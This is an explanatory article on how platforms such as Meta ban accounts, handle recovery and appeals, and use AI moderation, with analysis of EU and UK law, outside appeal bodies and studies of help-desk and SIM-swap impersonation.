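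The journalist got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there, and they escalated her complaint twice. Meta removed the post with the slur after the first escalation, but it did not identify the threats and disable the account until after the second. The Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. People who report threats therefore need a reviewer they can reach as much as people who lose accounts do.

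The Board also criticised how Meta treated the account holder, arguing that faster action would have given him more chances to correct his behaviour. That seems generous, since Meta had already restricted his account ten times, but the Board's other criticisms are stronger. Meta can ban an account for accumulating strikes or for a single "egregious" violation, and its public pages don't clearly distinguish the two. According to one page, a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, but according to another, it may follow ten. Reviewers also lack a clear framework for deciding what counts as egregious.

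On Instagram, Meta's only temporary penalty is to stop a user from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do. A small shop could therefore go from warnings and removed posts straight to a permanent ban. The Board suggested suspending the user's ability to post for a set period instead, which would make a mistaken penalty much easier to reverse.

### Appeals and notice of automation

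Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for Meta and other social media companies. On appeals, it said companies should:

- let users explain in writing why the decision was wrong, while they can still see the company's justification and any exceptions in the policy;
- explore labels such as "it's satire" that users could attach to an appeal;
- avoid running an appeal through the same automated process that made the decision;
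- use AI to make reviews more accurate, but prioritise human review in edge cases, especially for bans after a single violation.

On notice and reasons, it said they should:

- tell users promptly, in a language they understand, which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal;
- disclose what role automation played in the review and the penalty;
- disclose the role of any government request;
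- give users a downloadable record of their violations, penalties and appeals, which they can still open after a ban.

The digital rights group DRF told the Board that users often don't learn which post earned them a strike. Its *Submission Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) argues that these users can't make a meaningful case on appeal. For example, a user can hardly argue that a post was satire without knowing which post was penalized.

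The principles don't guarantee everyone a human reviewer, so access to one depends heavily on who decides what counts as an edge case. If the software that imposed the ban also sorts the appeals, the mistakes it made with the highest confidence scores will look like easy cases. The ban on the children's gym may well have looked like an easy case. The Board's list of figures that companies should publish also omits how many users appeal, how many appeals a person reads and how many succeed. Those numbers would help a great deal in judging whether appeals work.

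A second automated review can still help if it takes account of something the first one missed, and one did restore the No Kings account. But people had to find the cause. Meta eventually said it was a tool based on Anthropic's Claude that was reading profiles and posts at about four times the earlier volume, according to The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings' Instagram in the Middle of Event*. The organisers said the explanation still didn't add up. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that, days after the suspension, the Board criticised "recurrent enforcement failures" around elections, including the removal of activist accounts in the United States.

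### Meta's reply and the next case

Meta welcomed the June decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an update after reviewing what it called the Board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. In July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reported that Meta had said it would respond in two months. Meta does not appear to have published a fuller response since. It generally commits to answering the Board's recommendations within 60 days, although they aren't binding, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. But the pilot contained no formal recommendations, so Meta may not think that commitment applies.

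Michael McConnell, a member of the Board, made a harsher criticism in an article separate from the decision, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Many bans are inexplicable, he wrote, "and not only inexplicable: unexplained." Neither McConnell nor the Board wants to remove AI from the process. He gave Meta credit for its AI support assistant, and the Board's decision said that such assistants may help explain the rules, provided their answers match the actual policies.

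The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, and it announced a new case on 2 December 2026. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) reports that Meta disabled an Instagram account in February over a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and a racial slur in the account's name. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. The owner didn't appeal. An appeal would have needed a different reviewer, since a person had already found against him.

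### Paying to reach a person

Most of Meta's users have no obvious way to reach a person with power over their account. The users who succeeded had help from a reporter or from a contact inside the company.

Meta also sells access to support staff. The Oversight Board notes that its paid subscription, Meta Verified, includes "24/7 access to email or chat agent support". Some banned users told the Board that they had opened new accounts to buy the subscription and still got no meaningful help. Others said that Meta disabled their new accounts too, because it forbids banned users from opening another. These comments come mostly from people with a grievance, since users whom paid support helped had little reason to write to the Board. But if Meta's rule against new accounts works as they describe, a banned user may have to break it to buy support.

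There are decent arguments for charging. A fee pays for staff and discourages spammers from filing thousands of appeals by script. Phone companies fund their support lines from customers' bills. But paid support works best for people who subscribe before anything goes wrong, such as businesses that already know how much they depend on their accounts. Someone who uses Instagram to keep in touch with family probably won't think of subscribing until the account is gone.

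Charging for appeals also gives Meta an awkward incentive, because every mistaken ban gives a user a reason to subscribe. Users can resent this even if the company doesn't intend it. Payment also doesn't prove ownership, since a hijacker can pay too. It would be fairer to charge for faster advice on ordinary questions and keep reviews of permanent bans and disputed ownership free. If automated appeals became a problem, the platform could take a small deposit and return it to anyone who appealed in good faith.

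Even a subscriber who reaches a person may find that the person, like Microsoft's support agents, has no power to reverse a mistake.

### An escalation, step by step

The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, argues for mandatory human review before a permanent ban on an established account run by a person. Its *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* limits this to established accounts because human review is expensive and one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. It also calls for appeals with a clear time limit and temporary restrictions on the account in the meantime.

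A platform could build an escalation process on those lines:

1. The system sends a case to a person if the proposed ban is permanent and the account is established, or if two people claim the same account. An owner can also request a person after an automated refusal.
2. The platform restricts or freezes the account but deletes nothing. It gives the owner a case number and a way to follow the case without logging in.
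3. Software prepares a summary with the disputed post, the rule, the automated decision, recent logins and changes of contact point. It attaches the owner's statement in full.
4. A reviewer who did not make the first decision examines the evidence.
5. The reviewer can restore the account and any linked accounts, or replace the ban with a smaller penalty.
6. The reviewer decides within five days. If the deadline passes, a supervisor takes over and lifts the restrictions, unless that would endanger someone or ownership is still in doubt.
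7. The owner receives written reasons that name the post, the rule, the evidence and the role of automation. If the ban was wrong, the platform records the correction so that its software doesn't repeat the ban.

Levi Beers, a Facebook user who lost his account in January 2026, used the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) to ask for human review, a way to download his messages and photos, and an internal record of whether a person or a model had made the decision. He could only guess that the ban was related to a campaign group he once ran on Facebook, which had been inactive since about 2018. Meta rejected his request for review without giving him a case number. Without one, a support agent or outside body may be unable to find the decision that the user is complaining about.

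If the system that made the mistake also writes the summary in step 3, it may leave out the details that would expose the mistake. In Rodney's case, a summary that said only "child exploitation material posted from this account" would be accurate but wouldn't help the reviewer, who would need to see when the login from an unfamiliar device took place. The reviewer should therefore be able to open the original records, and preferably read the owner's statement before the automated verdict.

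Human review can also fail. In 2025, the BBC reported on a man banned from Instagram and understood that a human moderator had double-checked and upheld the ban, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case. The record in step 7 is meant to prevent a second ban like this. One of the influencers in the New York Times article also lost a restored account within days, but Meta gave copyright as the reason the second time, so such a record might not have helped him.

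Reviewers need tighter limits in disputes over who owns an account than in disputes over a post, because an impostor may also reach the reviewer and could win the account with a convincing story. The reviewer should have to base the decision on specific evidence, such as the account's earlier devices and contact details, and a second person could approve the transfer of a valuable account. Only the successful claimant should get the full reasons, so that an impostor learns nothing from them.

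### How many reviewers this takes

The number of reviewers depends mainly on how many people appeal. Take the invented platform with 1,000,000 recovery requests, and suppose it receives them in one month. Its lenient check locks out 49,500 owners. If half of them appeal, the platform has 24,750 appeals to review. At 20 minutes each, the work takes

24,750 × 20 / 60 = 8,250 hours

A full-time reviewer might spend 120 hours a month on cases and the rest on training, breaks and quality checks. To cover 8,250 hours of cases a month, the platform needs about 69 reviewers (8,250 / 120 = 68.75). If each costs $80,000 a year, the total is about $5.5 million a year, or roughly $19 per appeal. A platform with a million recovery requests a month can afford that, and it is far cheaper than having people handle every request.

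The estimate changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Appeals a month | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the locked-out owners appeal | 24,750 | 8,250 | 69 |
| Half of the rejected impostors appeal too | 29,650 | 9,883 | 83 |
| Only owners appeal, but one case in ten takes two hours | 24,750 | 12,375 | 104 |
| The platform uses the strict check, and half of the locked-out owners appeal | 74,250 | 24,750 | 207 |

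The second row also shows that reviewing appeals is harder than the original check. Impostors made 1% of the recovery requests, but they make about one in six of the appeals, because the check has already let most of the genuine owners through. A reviewer who gets used to seeing genuine owners and approves nearly everyone would hand thousands of accounts to impostors.

Bans could produce far more appeals. McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, most of which are presumably fakes that nobody will defend. If Meta disabled 2 billion and one in 1,000 led to an appeal, it would need about 460 reviewers at the same pace. If one in 100 did, it would need about 4,600. Spammers could push the number higher by automating their appeals. Limiting guaranteed human review to established accounts, as the Integrity Institute suggests, would make the workload much more manageable.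 But the platform would still need a way to correct mistaken bans on new accounts, whose owners may have just joined or may have lost an older account to a hijacker.

A team that can just handle an average month also can't absorb a surge in appeals. The 69 reviewers can finish 24,840 appeals a month, only 90 more than normally arrive. If a faulty update doubled the appeals for one month, about 24,700 would be left over, and at 90 a month the team would need more than 20 years to clear them. With 83 reviewers, about 19,600 would be left over, which would take about four months to clear. Even four months is far too long for a five-day deadline, so the platform would need to bring in trained staff from other work, or identify the faulty update and reverse all of its bans at once.

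## The case for appeal outside the company, and what the law provides

Even a careful reviewer on Meta's staff works for the company that made the mistake. Meta gains little by reopening a ban on a free account, and it has to pay for the reviewer's time. It also holds nearly all the evidence, including the login history and the post that led to the ban. After Meta refused Camille Hanson's appeal, she had nobody left at the company to appeal to. Supporters of outside appeal want someone Meta doesn't employ to be able to review cases like hers.

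Journalists already hear appeals from banned users informally. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about banned accounts in 2025, according to *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Meta frequently reversed the bans that the BBC raised with it. But a public body with fixed rules would also have to take the cases that reporters find too dull to cover.

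Outside rulings on many separate disputes can also show where a platform keeps making the same mistake, as *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) argues. Hughes has an interest in the matter because he runs one of the bodies that make these rulings. But his point is a good one, since a banned user can't tell whether an error affected one account or ten thousand.

Outside appeal is limited because the reviewer still needs the company's evidence and, unless its decisions are binding, the company's cooperation in carrying them out. The EU has had outside appeal bodies for about two years, long enough to see how much this dependence matters.

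### Four rights in the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Four articles in the text published by the Council of the EU matter most to account owners.

Article 12 requires online services to give users a single point of contact for direct and rapid communication. Users must be able to choose how they communicate, and the options can't rely solely on automated tools. This applies to all users and any account problem. But the article doesn't require the person who answers to have any power over the account, so a company could probably comply with staff who only send links to help pages.

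Article 17 entitles users to a clear and specific statement of reasons when a platform suspends their account because of something they posted. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the user supposedly broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. Hanson works from Portugal, so EU law should protect her. If Meta never told her which post was the problem, its notice would hardly meet this standard. After a hijack, the statement may not reach the account's owner, because the platform sends it to the contact details it has on file, which may by then belong to the hijacker.

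Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must reverse a ban without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content broke no rule, or that the user's own conduct doesn't justify the penalty. The second ground suits an owner whose account was banned for a hijacker's post, because the post broke the rules but the owner didn't write it. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". One employee overseeing software that handles thousands of complaints might satisfy that wording, so a refusal that arrives within minutes doesn't prove a breach.

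Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement. The user can also go to court at any stage. Meta told Hanson that she could not request another review, but Article 21 entitles users in the EU to one.

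In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's internal complaints system did not let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, the Commission found that users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must add a text box where users can explain their appeal and let them attach up to three files.

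Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reports that Meta avoided a fine, and quotes the company as saying that the changes give users "more detailed appeal options". If the preliminary finding was right, many users who appealed before the changes had no way to say what was wrong. An account owner among them couldn't have told Meta that a hijacker wrote the post.

Internal appeals can change a lot of decisions. Automattic, the company behind the blogging site Tumblr, reports 8,288 user appeals for the second half of 2025. It reversed or altered its decision in 42% of them, or 47% excluding duplicates. The figures combine removed posts with suspended accounts, so the rate for accounts alone could be quite different.

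National regulators also take complaints. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 under the EU's Digital Services Act in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of its annual report. The most common complaints were about accounts and services being restricted without adequate reasons. The regulator opened 26 proceedings, which may improve a platform's behaviour in general but won't quickly restore a particular user's account.

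### What happens at an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, belongs to a network of nine out-of-court bodies. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Meta funded that board, so the connection invites suspicion, but the Centre has openly criticized Meta.

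A user fills in a form, and the Centre's staff check whether the dispute falls within its scope. They ask the platform for the content that led to the decision and judge whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform doesn't provide the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without having examined the content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found 12,400 of them eligible and made 10,285 decisions.

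| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, and the Centre disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed, and the Centre agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won about 88% of the decisions, but mostly because the platform sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing to review. When the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platforms, but this figure probably overstates disagreement for the same reason.

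The 59% isn't an estimate of platforms' overall error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to take it to an outside body, and many of the disputes came from organisations that look for hate speech platforms have failed to remove.

Users fare much worse in disputes over banned accounts. The Centre began accepting these disputes in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category.

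| Stage, up to March 2026 | Account suspensions |
|---|---|
| Requests from users | More than 14,000 |
| Within the Centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after the Centre saw the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Decided against the platform after that review | About 50 |

About one request in a hundred led to a decision based on the evidence. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The Centre says platforms also wrongly claimed that bans for repeated violations fall outside Article 21.

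The Centre sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the cases it could examine, so these bans may have been right more often than decisions about individual posts. However, the sample is small, and platforms may find it easier to produce evidence for their clearest cases.

A review of the content may not help the owner of a hijacked account. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension and judges whether it broke the platform's rules. If a hijacker posted it, it may well have. The Centre also excludes disputes over hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's hacked account over alleged child exploitation material, and a European in her position would face two of those exclusions.

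Winning doesn't guarantee the platform will act. The Centre made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Those disputes were about harmful posts rather than bans, and the Centre gets no consistent data on what platforms do after any of its decisions. TikTok did tell the Centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user, whose post the Centre found was not hate speech.

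The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and Article 21 doesn't require a platform to preserve the account in the meantime. If the platform deletes the account before the decision, the owner can win the dispute and still be unable to recover the account.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

EU data protection law offers a route that doesn't depend on what the account owner posted. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

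A ban that closes someone's business probably has a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but it's much less clear that losing a rarely used account with holiday photographs does. The company can also avoid Article 22 by showing that a person took part in the decision, so it matters how much that person must do.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained their qualifications or level of knowledge. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them.

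In a second Uber ruling that day, on drivers' access to their data, the court found that the company also assigned trips and set prices through automated decisions with significant effects. Neither ruling binds courts in other countries, but the owner of an Instagram account could reasonably cite the deactivation case if a reviewer approved the software's decision within seconds without opening the login history.

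In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. It ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring case, that people can ask which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that could weaken the right to avoid automated decisions. It would reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

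The UK has already relaxed its version of the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, companies can leave most of their significant decisions to software without one of the three grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token review shouldn't exempt a company from these duties. These rights matter more to British users because they can't take disputes to the EU's out-of-court bodies.

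Both the EU and the UK keep stricter limits for sensitive data, including face data used to identify someone. If software alone rejects a video selfie and the consequences are serious, the platform will usually need to have obtained the account owner's explicit consent to use the selfie that way. The owner should also be able to ask for a person to review the decision.

People who earn their living through an app are getting stronger rights. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker gets written reasons and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation.

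The directive covers people who do work that a platform organises, such as driving or delivering food. It gives a courier whose account is suspended by mistake the right to a human decision. These rules would also suit many small businesses on Instagram, but a shop that only advertises there almost certainly falls outside the directive, so Hanson has to rely on the more general rules.

### Laws on reaching a person

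Some governments have approached the problem through customer service law. Spain adopted a law in December 2025 that entitles customers to speak to a person on request and gives companies 15 working days to resolve most complaints. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law covers essential services such as energy, water and telecoms, and large companies in other sectors. It's less certain how it will apply to people who use a social network without paying.

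No general US federal law gives people a right to contest the loss of an online account. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and to transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill is aimed mainly at call centres, so even if it passed, it might do little for Instagram users, most of whom have no support line to call.

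The EU may go further. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on how businesses treat consumers. It would give consumers a right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* explains that companies could keep their chatbots but would have to offer human staff to existing customers who cannot find a solution. The article lists social media among the services the act would cover.

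Limiting the right to "existing customers" could make it hard for owners to use after a hijack. The company's record then shows the hijacker's email address, so the owner may have to prove she is a customer before she can speak to anyone about proving she owns the account. Lawmakers could avoid this by extending the right to anyone who claims to have lost an account.

Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on the text. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so nobody can rely on them before late 2027. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements, which is a much stronger incentive than a non-binding decision from an appeals body.

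### Which errors these rights reach

Most of these rights fit a mistaken ban much better than the errors an AI support agent is likely to make. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions that a platform imposes because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. When a selfie check rejects Ana, the platform is doubting that the account is hers, not objecting to anything she posted. On the most natural reading, Article 20 gives her no right to complain, and Article 21, which covers the same list of decisions, gives her no right to appeal to an outside body.

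Her lawyer could try two arguments. The first is that if the platform rejected her passport as a forgery, it has arguably decided that information she provided breaks its terms, which usually forbid false information. The second is that a permanent refusal has the same effect as closing her account, and Article 20 covers decisions to terminate a service. The second argument is weaker because Article 20 covers those decisions only when they are based on illegal content or a breach of terms. No court appears to have settled either point.

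An owner's rights can therefore depend on the reason the platform gives for locking the account. Most of the eligible suspensions that users brought to the Appeals Centre concerned alleged violations of "account policies". If Instagram suspends Ana's account because it thinks the account is fake, she can complain under Article 20, but if it says only that it couldn't verify her, she probably can't, even though she is locked out in both cases.

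An account hijack through support is even further outside Article 20 of the DSA, because sending a reset link to a stranger isn't a decision about the owner's content. The article applies only if the platform later bans the account for something the hijacker does with it. The owner therefore has more rights under the DSA if the hijacker gets the account banned by posting something illegal than if the hijacker only reads her messages.

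| Route | Mistaken ban | Refused recovery | Hijack through support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact under DSA Article 12 | Yes, but no right to a decision | Yes, but no right to a decision | Yes, but no right to a decision |
| Reasons and complaint under DSA Articles 17 and 20 | Yes | Probably not, unless the platform alleges a breach of its terms | Only if a ban follows |
| Outside body under DSA Article 21 | Yes, but not binding | Probably not | Only if a ban follows; the Appeals Centre excludes hacked accounts |
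| Human review under GDPR Article 22 or the UK rules | If software decided alone and the effect is serious | On the same conditions | Arguable |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers' accounts only | Workers only, and arguable | Workers only, and arguable |
| Spain's customer service law | A person to talk to, if the company is covered | The same | The same |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | A person to talk to, if adopted | The same, for existing customers | The same, for existing customers |

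For a refused account recovery, Article 22 of the GDPR is probably the best of these routes. A platform might reply that a failed attempt isn't a decision with serious effects, since the owner can try again. That reply is reasonable after one attempt but much less so after the tenth. The owner also has to show that she is the person the data concerns, which is the point in dispute. Article 22 would at least require the platform to let a person consider her evidence.

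After a hijack, the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data may be more useful than Article 22. If the account lists the hijacker's email address as Ana's, the record is wrong, and she can demand that the company correct it without undue delay. She can also ask for a copy of her data, which may help her see what changed. Neither right was designed for account recovery, and a company that doubts her identity can ask for more proof before it responds.

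Ordinary consumer arbitration might fill part of the gap. *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) updates the European Union's rules on settling consumer disputes out of court. A complaint about a lost account could count as a dispute over a service, but companies can generally decline to take part unless another law requires them to.

### Cost, consistency and abuse

Under the DSA, the platform pays the outside body's fees if the user wins. If the platform wins, it can't recover its costs from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Companies can fairly object that this lets anyone cause them expense while paying almost nothing.

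The expense currently looks small. If each dispute cost a platform €100 in fees, the Appeals Centre's 12,400 eligible disputes would have cost about €1.24 million over the year, spread among the companies behind six services. If better publicity brought in 100 times as many disputes, the fees would reach €124 million, and the companies would also need many more staff to find the evidence. The companies could reduce these costs by correcting more mistakes in their own appeals.

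The tech industry association CCIA Europe warned in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that national regulators might apply different standards of expertise when they certify these bodies, leading to inconsistent decisions. Users can choose any certified body that handles their kind of dispute, and a body that depends on fees has some reason to attract users by siding with them. The DSA forbids linking its members' pay to the outcome, but the body still has an interest in a steady supply of cases. Publishing each body's overturn rate, with default decisions counted separately, would make a biased body easier to spot.

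YouTube "strongly" disputed the findings of the Appeals Centre's October 2025 report because the Centre had not reviewed all the content in question, according to Black Belt News Network. This objection is weak, because YouTube sent the Centre no content to review until after the report.

Free appeals also attract spammers and people with hopeless cases. Nearly half the disputes sent to the Appeals Centre were ineligible, although many were probably honest requests about hacked accounts or other matters it doesn't handle. The DSA provides some protection against abuse by letting platforms refuse to engage with a dispute that a dispute settlement body has already resolved, and by requiring them to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

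Many disputes from one source aren't necessarily abuse. One non-profit organisation submitted hundreds of disputes over racist comments after a single football match. When the Centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of them and disagreed with Meta every time.

The companies have a better objection when the dispute is about ownership. To decide who owns Ana's account, an outside body would need her login history, earlier contact details and perhaps her identity documents, and would have to keep them secure. If its decisions were binding, an impostor who deceived it could take the account after the platform had correctly refused to hand it over.

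Lawmakers could reduce that danger by limiting what the outside body can order. They could let it order the company to freeze an account, preserve the data and put the case before a person who had no part in the first decision. A mistaken order would then cause a delay and some extra work, but it wouldn't give the account to a stranger.

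## Do people make fewer identity and appeal errors than automated systems?

Supporters of human review and outside appeal want difficult cases to reach a person. That helps account owners only if people judge those cases better than software does, and Meta says its software already judges posts better than its staff do. The answer may well differ between identity checks and ban appeals. In an identity check, the reviewer compares a stranger's proofs with a record, and the stranger may be lying. In a ban appeal, the reviewer decides whether a post broke a rule and, if the account was hijacked, who wrote the post.

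### Help desks that let strangers in

In July 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that ran its staff help desk. According to CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack*, the complaint alleges that on 11 August 2023 criminals phoned the help desk and asked for access. Cognizant's staff allegedly gave them passwords, reset their two-factor authentication and changed the phone number that received login codes, without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million.

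These are Clorox's allegations, although the complaint quotes recorded calls. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had performed them reasonably, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

Clorox says it had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for checking callers, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. Six months before the attack, a Cognizant team leader had confirmed the training with the words "Educated the team." Clorox also alleges in its complaint that callers got the same employee's 2FA reset several times in one day and that nobody questioned it. If the complaint is right, these staff missed a very odd pattern, even though one argument for human staff is that they notice such patterns.

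Staff who ask every question on their list can still let in a caller who has the right answers. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that the criminals behind an intrusion in April 2025 had impersonated someone whose details they already had, and that a third party was involved. The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. The casino company MGM Resorts told investors that an intrusion in September 2023 would reduce its earnings by about $100 million. Press reports traced that intrusion to a call to its help desk, though MGM's filing doesn't describe how the criminals got in.

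All three help desks served thousands of employees, while a consumer platform has to identify millions of strangers. Nobody publishes the calls that help desks correctly refuse, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Fifty requests to move a phone number

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) came much closer to measuring an error rate. The Princeton researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US phone companies, and used them for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card, playing an impostor who knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer.

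The companies granted 39 of the 50 requests.

| Company | Granted, out of 10 | Accepted details of recent calls | Accepted details of the last payment | Accepted no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last three columns separate two kinds of failure. In 30 of the calls, the employee asked for proof and the caller supplied it. The company's rules were at fault, because an outsider can influence both the list of recent calls and the record of the last payment. An AI agent or a web form with the same rules would have granted those 30 requests too.

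In the other nine calls, the employee changed the SIM although the caller had proved nothing. Lee and colleagues infer that the companies' computer systems didn't enforce the check, so it depended on the employee remembering to do it. A server-side check would have stopped all nine changes. Those nine calls were 18% of the 50 calls, or 45% of the 20 calls to Tracfone and US Mobile. Both rates are far too high for a step that gives the caller someone's login codes.

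Callers could also keep guessing, since one right answer was enough even after several wrong ones. One AT&T employee told the caller whether guesses at a date were getting closer, and several US Mobile employees read out parts of the customer's address. Lee and colleagues recommend hiding a customer's details from staff until the caller has passed the check. An AI agent needs the same restriction, because it can reveal anything in the records it reads.

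The sample is small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, because 0.74^10 is roughly 5%. Prepaid accounts may also have had weaker protection than accounts with a monthly bill. Practice has changed since 2019, too. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped accepting call records as proof. But real impostors often know much more than a name and number, so the researchers regard their result as a lower bound. The FCC cited the study more than 50 times when it adopted its SIM rules in 2023.

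The study's bigger gap is that it included no honest customers who had forgotten their PIN. It measured hijacks but not lockouts, so it can't show what the companies gained by being lenient.

### Comparing faces

Face checks allow a more direct comparison between people and software. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare a photograph with a person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones, with no measurable difference by experience.

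In NIST's tests, the leading face-matching programs do much better than that with clear photographs, so an account owner who wants a person to compare the selfie with the profile picture is probably asking for the less accurate method. A person is more useful when the profile picture shows only a dog or a shopfront, and someone has to judge who owns the account from previously used devices, invoices and the owner's explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how well people or AI agents do that.

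### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta's best-known comparison of people and AI is the 13% figure its spokesman gave in reply to the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the figure comes from tests since March 2026 of how well language models enforce content policies. Meta says the models also caught 10% more violations than people did.

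Meta ran the tests itself, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* describes them as internal. None of these reports states how many posts, which languages or which policies the tests covered. The claim is about content, so it doesn't show whether the AI can tell an account's owner from an impostor.

Measuring errors also requires a standard for which decisions are correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying it. If Meta got the 13% this way, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the AI agreed with senior staff more often than ordinary staff did. That would still be useful to know, but the AI would share any mistake that senior staff make consistently, and the test would count it as correct. According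 to heise online, Meta also trained the models partly on people's past decisions in appeals, so they may have learned the reviewers' habits as well as the rules.

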